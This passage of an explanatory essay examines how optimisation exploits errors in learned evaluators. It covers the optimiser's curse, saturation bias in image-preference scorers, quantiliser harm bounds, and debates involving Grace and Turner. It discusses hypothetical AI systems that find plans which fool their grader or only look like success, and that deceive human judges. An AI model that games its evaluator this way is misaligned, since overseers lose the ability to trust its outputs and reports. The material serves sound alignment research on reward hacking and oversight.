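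In the article's example, five actions are each worth 10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. These figures imply that one of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

The Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If values across all ten actions have mean −5 and standard deviation 15, treating them as normally distributed gives an action with estimate $r$ and error $\tau$ the corrected value

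$$-5 + \frac{15^2}{15^2 + \tau^2}\,(r + 5).$$

The highest estimate among the five bad actions is typically 96, which the correction reduces to −2.8. The highest estimate among the good actions falls only from 12.3 to 12.0, so that action now ranks well above the bad one.

More generally, if the prior and the error model are right, the corrected value of every action is its true expected value given the data. The choice depends only on the same data, so the chosen action is worth, on average, exactly its corrected value, however many actions are compared. Under these assumptions, the Bayesian reply is a complete answer, and searching harder does no harm.

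The correction can fail when the model of uncertainty is itself wrong. Suppose it gives one of the bad actions an error of 2 when the true error is 100. The correction then barely changes that action's estimate, and the action beats the good ones about 37% of the time. With ten such mistakes, the chance that at least one of them wins is 99%. A wider search finds errors in the uncertainty just as it finds errors in the score. Tian and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when the world model's failing plans ended in states that looked ordinary.

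Arbital also distinguishes the current estimate, the formal target it estimates, and what people really want. Gathering more evidence brings the estimate closer to the target, but it can't close a gap between the target and what people want. It also removes the uncertainty that had been keeping the optimiser cautious. For example, if the target is "the answer that raters choose" and raters favour confident answers too much, more ratings will make every member of an ensemble overrate confident answers with greater certainty.

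Extreme caution doesn't solve the problem either, according to the article, because it could stop a system from acting at all, and developers would then start making exceptions. But the article acknowledges that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and that it does little harm when score and value are jointly normal, as in the earlier model of value plus normal error. Kwa and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing conditions. The argument doesn't establish how wide a search must be before it finds an error in the uncertainty, and best-of-16 from a good base model may often be too narrow to find one.

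### Checking with a biased score

Checking the samples with a different evaluator may not reveal the damage either. In image generation, this second evaluator is usually a network trained on people's choices between pictures, such as HPS v2. *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that these networks tend to give higher scores to images made with strong guidance. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", raising the strength of classifier-free guidance from 5.5 to 20 increased the HPS v2 score from 31.5 to 32.6, even though the colours became garish.

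This matters for research on guidance, because many new methods turn out to strengthen it without saying so. To measure this, the paper takes the noise that the network predicts with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and without it, $\epsilon_u$. Classifier-free guidance uses $\epsilon_u + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$, where $\omega$ is the strength. If another method uses the noise $\tilde\epsilon$ at some step, its effective strength there is

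$$\omega_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\tilde\epsilon - \epsilon_u)\cdot(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)}{\lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u \rVert^2}.$$

To be fair, each method should be compared with ordinary guidance at the method's average strength over all steps, rather than at the default strength. The table shows how often HPS v2 scored each method's image higher on 3,200 prompts. The images were generated with SDXL, for which the default strength was 5.5.

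| Method | Effective strength | Wins against default strength | Wins against matched strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% |

On a smaller set of 100 prompts, the first fell from 90% to 74% and the second from 82% to 68%. When results were averaged over five different scores, only Z-Sampling stayed clearly ahead of ordinary guidance on all three prompt sets.

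*Guidance Matters* introduces TDG as a decoy to show how easily a method can look good. TDG blanks out half of the prompt's words at random and steers away from the result, with settings chosen to maximise wins on HPS v2. At matched strength it has no advantage. APG has the opposite problem. It is designed to prevent oversaturated colours, and the paper attributes its poor results to the scorers' bias towards saturation. When the researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs, HPS v2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them.

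Not all of the higher score is false. Stronger guidance also made images follow their prompts better, raising the overall result on GenEval from 55.8% to as much as 59.6%. On a large set of captions, though, HPS v2 ranked three settings in exactly the reverse order of their distance from real photographs:

| Setting | HPS v2 (higher is better) | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
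| Default guidance | 28.73 | 13.56 |
| Guidance matched to Z-Sampling | 29.22 | 14.21 |
| Z-Sampling | 29.56 | 17.32 |

The evidence consists of automatic scores and example pictures, so it doesn't establish which images people would choose. *Guidance Matters* cites research finding that people enjoy saturated colours, and HPS v2 may have learned this preference correctly but extended it too far. The newer HPS v3 has the same bias, and Z-Sampling's win rate under it falls from 79% to 67% after the strength is matched. Matching the strength removes only the bias the researchers knew about.

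Checking evaluators against two independent references would be better than using one. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in a single reference score looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators under test, and that a second reference with unrelated errors makes it possible to tell the two apart. But such a pair is hard to find. Two learned references from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

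In mathematics, exact answers can serve as one of the references. Afrin and Shihab used them to try to certify a limit on how much a search could exploit their evaluators. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the variance they were trying to bound, which was typically 0.017. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

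## Whether sampling avoids the failures of maximising

If nobody can certify an evaluator, we can still rely on it less. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples from a good base model requires a much less reliable evaluator than searching over every possible output. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, disagree about how much this helps. Some argue that future planners could sample good plans the way image generators sample faces, without searching for the plan with the highest score.

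### The argument from generated faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, meaning that if an AI system learned all of them except one, such as the dislike of boredom, the future it produced might be worthless.

Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. But generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces that she did not hand-pick, and recalls only one bad failure, a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, just as a person listing human values may forget boredom, but a network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors. These errors may not matter if values close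 to her own would also produce a good world.

Critics object that a face generator only has to produce typical faces, whereas an AI system with a goal searches for outcomes of unusually high value. They think the fair comparison is with the image that a face detector would rate highest among all possible images, which probably wouldn't look human. DeepDream, an older program, produced nightmarish images by altering pictures to raise a network's response.

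Defenders of the comparison answer that modern generators don't work like DeepDream. More computation or training makes a diffusion model's faces more realistic, not more extreme. A planner could likewise combine a learned model of realistic plans with an evaluator that picks out the good ones, as Diffuser does on a small scale. Someone who wants a good essay should sample from the distribution of good essays, because a network that only recognises good essays lacks the information needed to write one.

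Grace's examples came from a website that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), not a diffusion model. A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. So the generator did optimise against a learned evaluator, and still produced good faces. But the discriminator kept learning from the generator's latest images, as in the relabelling loop of the previous section. Unlike labels for the quality of a protein or a plan, the discriminator's labels require no measurements, since every generated image counts as fake. One critic predicts that the faces would turn strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued.

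Another defender points out that setting a face generator's random inputs to zero, their most likely value, gives an ordinary face. But the most likely inputs don't necessarily produce the most likely image, and neither image has to be the one that a detector rates highest.

### Guidance as restrained optimisation

A model trained only on faces can produce a face without an evaluator. With a general image model, guidance by a face classifier applies optimisation pressure towards whatever the classifier recognises as a face, and the base model limits that pressure. The critics accept that this limit works, but argue that it sacrifices quality for typicality. Faces are common in photographs, so little quality is lost in that case. The critics predict that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or grotesque faces when guided by a face classifier. The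 best plans may be as unusual as faces would be for that model.

None of the experiments in the earlier sections tests this prediction directly. The closest is Li and colleagues' experiment with a hopping robot, which did worse when the requested reward was very high, even though all the labels were correct.

The defenders reply that a planner can learn from its own simulated plans and so gradually extend what it considers normal. This does extend its range, but it also loosens the restraint. If the base model learns its own guided samples perfectly, $n$ rounds at strength $\lambda$ produce

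$$p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)} \cdots e^{\lambda r(x)} = p(x)\,e^{n\lambda r(x)}$$

up to a constant, the same as a single round at strength $n\lambda$. In the one-dimensional example, five cautious rounds at $\lambda = 2$ move the samples to an average of 10, where the true gain has vanished. The defenders would retrain the evaluator alongside the generator, which again requires new labels.

They also dispute what failure would look like. If a strong generator works with a weak evaluator, they expect a user who asks for a happy person to get a realistic picture of a corpse rather than a monstrous face. They consider an unrealistic plan fairly harmless because it would fail. They find it encouraging that networks could recognise images very well years before they could generate realistic ones, since this suggests that recognising bad plans may be easier than producing good ones.

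The classifier experiments contradict part of this. In Shen and colleagues' failed indigo-bird run, a diffusion model produced an image that satisfied the classifier without showing the bird. The defenders concede that a very high guidance strength produces bizarre images, but blame a badly chosen setting. But we can't tell from the evaluator's score which settings are bad.

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* doubts that the comparison covers the systems people worry about. A superintelligent AI with a goal would itself search powerfully through a model of the world, whereas a diffusion model does something like energy minimisation and doesn't search on its own. However, developers already add search with best-of-$n$ and particle methods, so whether the system searches depends on how people use the model as well as on how it works.

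### What a perfect judge would leave unsolved

Some critics think that better evaluators wouldn't be enough. Even if perfect human labellers replaced the learned network, on a hard enough task it might be easier for an AI system to produce something that only looks like success than to do the work. The labellers would also have to judge plans before anyone carried them out, and nobody can reliably predict the results of a complicated plan.

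These labellers judge perfectly only what they can see, so their verdict still isn't the true objective. One defender also makes this point, and adds that developers could expose deception by testing systems in sealed simulations. He also sees no reason why imperfect planning should lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones.

That last claim may hold for a plan drawn at random, but it fails for the plan with the highest score, because selection favours overrated plans, as Tian and colleagues found on Wall. The experiments with planners measured success in a simulator, so they provide no evidence about how good an outcome has to be before it fools human judges.

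### Quantilisers

The quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, lies between sampling and maximising. It ranks the base model's outputs by the evaluator's score, keeps the highest-scoring outputs that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base model's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. At $q = 1$ it is the base model, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser. Drawing 10,000 samples, keeping the 100 with the highest scores, and picking one of these at random approximates $q = 0.01$.

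Let $c(x) \geq 0$ be the harm that output $x$ would do, which the evaluator may know nothing about. An output in the top fraction has its base probability divided by $q$, and every other output has probability zero. (If several outputs tie at the boundary, the quantiliser keeps only part of their probability.) So for every $x$,

$$p_q(x) \leq \frac{p(x)}{q}.$$

Multiplying by $c(x)$ and summing over all outputs gives

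$$\mathbb{E}_{p_q}[c(x)] = \sum_x p_q(x)\,c(x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c(x)].$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base model, or 100 times for $q = 0.01$. The bound doesn't depend on the evaluator's score, so it holds even if an adversary designed the evaluator.

| Harmful share of base outputs | Largest possible share at q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- |
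| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | All of them |

The quantiliser also achieves the highest average score possible when no output may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. It does this by giving the highest-scoring outputs the full increase until their probabilities sum to 1. With standard normal scores and $q = 0.01$, it samples from the top 1% of outputs, which average 2.67.

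Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee. It can return an output $x$ only if $x$ is among its $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,p(x)$, so its expected harm is at most $n$ times that of the base model. For $n = 100$, this limit is the same as for $q = 0.01$, and the average score is slightly lower, at 2.51.

A limit on the KL divergence doesn't provide this protection. The heavy-tailed construction of Kwa and colleagues made some outputs $10^{11}$ times as likely at a divergence of only 0.0025 nats, whereas a quantiliser at $q = 0.01$ can make an output at most 100 times as likely.

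### The same limit for guided planners

The planner that the defenders describe samples plans on the condition that they are good. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to plan $x$ being good. Exact conditional sampling then gives

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,g(x)}{\mathbb{E}_p[g]} \;\leq\; \frac{p(x)}{\mathbb{E}_p[g]},$$

because $g(x)$ can't exceed 1. If the evaluator gives plans from the base model an average probability of 0.01, conditioning increases expected harm by a factor of at most 100. This supports the claim that sampling differs from maximising, since even a badly mistaken evaluator can't make a one-in-a-billion plan common.

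But raising the guidance strength can remove this protection. Suppose the evaluator gives every plan a probability of 0.01, except for one disastrous plan, which it mistakenly gives a probability of 1. The base model produces that plan once in a billion samples. At $\lambda = 1$, exact tilting produces it about once in 10 million. At $\lambda = 5$, the disastrous plan has a weight of $1^5 = 1$ and every other plan has a weight of $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$, so the disastrous plan makes up 91% of the output.

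Softmax, which chooses options with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, came up in the debate as another alternative to always taking the best option. It selects less for noise in the estimates, but it is exponential tilting with a uniform base model. If one option scores 20 points more than another, softmax at $\lambda = 1$ chooses it about 500 million times as often, so a large overestimate still dominates.

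The limit applies to exact conditioning, so real guided samplers may exceed it even at $\lambda = 1$. For example, guidance based on a few samples can move the result too far from the base model.

### Where the bound is too weak

The bound depends on how rarely the base model produces harmful outputs. To guarantee at most one harmful output in 1,000 at $q = 0.01$, the base model's rate must be at most one in 100,000. Checking this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 samples with no harmful ones, and someone has to be able to recognise harmful outputs. A base model that imitates people can also produce rare actions at the wrong rate. If people take a dangerous action once in a million times but the model produces it once in 10,000, the bound has to be calculated from the model's rate.

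Difficult tasks require a small $q$. If one base plan in a billion would succeed, a quantiliser can succeed often only if $q$ is near $10^{-9}$, and the bound then allows up to about a billion times the base harm. This is an example of the trade-off between quality and typicality that critics describe. For such a task, improving the base model would help more than improving how plans are selected from it.

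Repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose a disaster requires a sequence of three particular actions, and the base model chooses each with a probability of 1%, so it produces the sequence once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that ranks complete plans at $q = 0.01$ produces it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A quantiliser that chooses each action separately at the same $q$ could produce it every time, if the evaluator ranks the dangerous action highest at every step. Even with complete plans, if the bound allows each plan a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, 1,000 plans could produce one disaster on average.

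The bound also doesn't guarantee any improvement. In the earlier example where half of the bad outputs outscored every good one, those overrated outputs make up a quarter of the total. A quantiliser at $q = 0.25$ keeps only these, so the average value falls from 0 to −1.

### Turner's argument against optimising a grader

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the problem starts earlier, with the decision to make a system care about its evaluator's output. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader (the evaluator) rates them. In his example, the designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the designers train the actor to want the highest grade.

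If this training succeeds, Turner argues, the actor doesn't care about diamonds at all. A plan that fools the grader serves its purpose as well as one that makes diamonds, and often better, because a false estimate can be higher than any true one. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so there are many candidates that might fool the grader. The designers then have to defend the grader against a search they built themselves. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

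He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about what she would judge to be hard work. A child who cares about her judgement gains by deceiving her, or even by finding flaws in his own mental picture of her, while a child who cares about working hard gains nothing from her mistakes. When the hard-working child's friends start talking about a video game before class, he foresees that he will be distracted and walks away, without searching for the plan that his mother would rate highest.

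Turner's argument concerns what a trained system is trying to achieve, so it doesn't rule out using graders to give rewards during training. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best isn't optimising a grader in his sense, because a high rating isn't the purpose of the planning. He expects few problems when the set of possible actions is small. He also concedes that a rubric can't be exploited if it rewards only one plan, written out in advance. The danger arises when the grader has to rate plans that its designers couldn't have specified.

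Turner advises against considering every possible plan. An agent that understands selection effects can foresee that an unrestricted search would return a plan that fools it, and so can choose not to run one.

### Whether instilled values escape the problem

The main objection is that instilled values can be wrong in the same way as a grader. An agent with the wrong values has no grader to fool, but it pursues the wrong thing just as hard. During training, a developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the agent for producing them, and so teach it to value pictures. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, make diamonds for a while, and later fill the universe with quartz. The mother's child might come to value difficulty itself and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

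The objection is consistent with the identification argument in the previous section. If every training example that contains a diamond also contains a pretty, transparent rock, the examples can't determine which of the two the agent will value. This holds whether training produces a separate grader or part of the agent's own motives.

The same critic argues that graders don't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the actor can't find their mistakes. A grader could also examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. Agents with values of their own may also have to defend them. An agent that makes diamonds might find a more efficient process that leaves some impurities, and would have to decide how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency would then test the limits of its own concept of a diamond.

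Turner answers that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. In his account, a value influences decisions in certain situations and is not a quantity that the agent maximises. He imagines having a value that controls all his decisions whenever he sees a particular QR code, and otherwise does nothing. This would seriously alter his values, but his life would probably turn out much the same. A grader, by contrast, can fail because it badly overrates a single plan. Turner adds that an agent that values diamonds wants to avoid being fooled, since that would leave it with fewer diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high grades looks for plans that fool the grader.

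The critic accepts that a weak or missing influence may do little harm, but his concern is with wrong values. An agent that values pictures of diamonds would be careful too, and would use that care to make more pictures. Turner agrees that an agent with bad values would be dangerous. His answer therefore removes one source of error, the gap between the grade and what the grader is supposed to measure, but not the risk of instilling the wrong values.

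Another critic points out that people join cults and adopt destructive ideologies even though they have their own values and consider few plans. An AI system that searched as widely as a whole society might encounter such ideas more often. Turner attributes many of these cases to other people deliberately spreading persuasive ideas, but he concedes that the example made him think dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed.

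The measured results support one of Turner's premises, that searches exploit learned evaluators and that adding more evaluators helps only partly, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with their ensembles. But his figures of 95% and 90% concern graders that face an intelligent actor, which none of these experiments tested. The experiments also don't show whether trained systems come to value the grade or the thing graded. The cross-entropy method and guided diffusion exploit errors without valuing anything, so an agent's good motives wouldn't by themselves stop its search from selecting overrated plans.

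Considering only a few plans reduces that selection. If value and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the highest-scoring of three plans is overrated by 0.6 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000, but the true gain falls by the same amount. If one plan in 10,000 is wildly overrated, a sample of three includes such a plan only 0.03% of the time. These figures assume that the process generating the plans hasn't already been trained towards high scores from the evaluator. If it has, even the first plan it proposes may be overrated.
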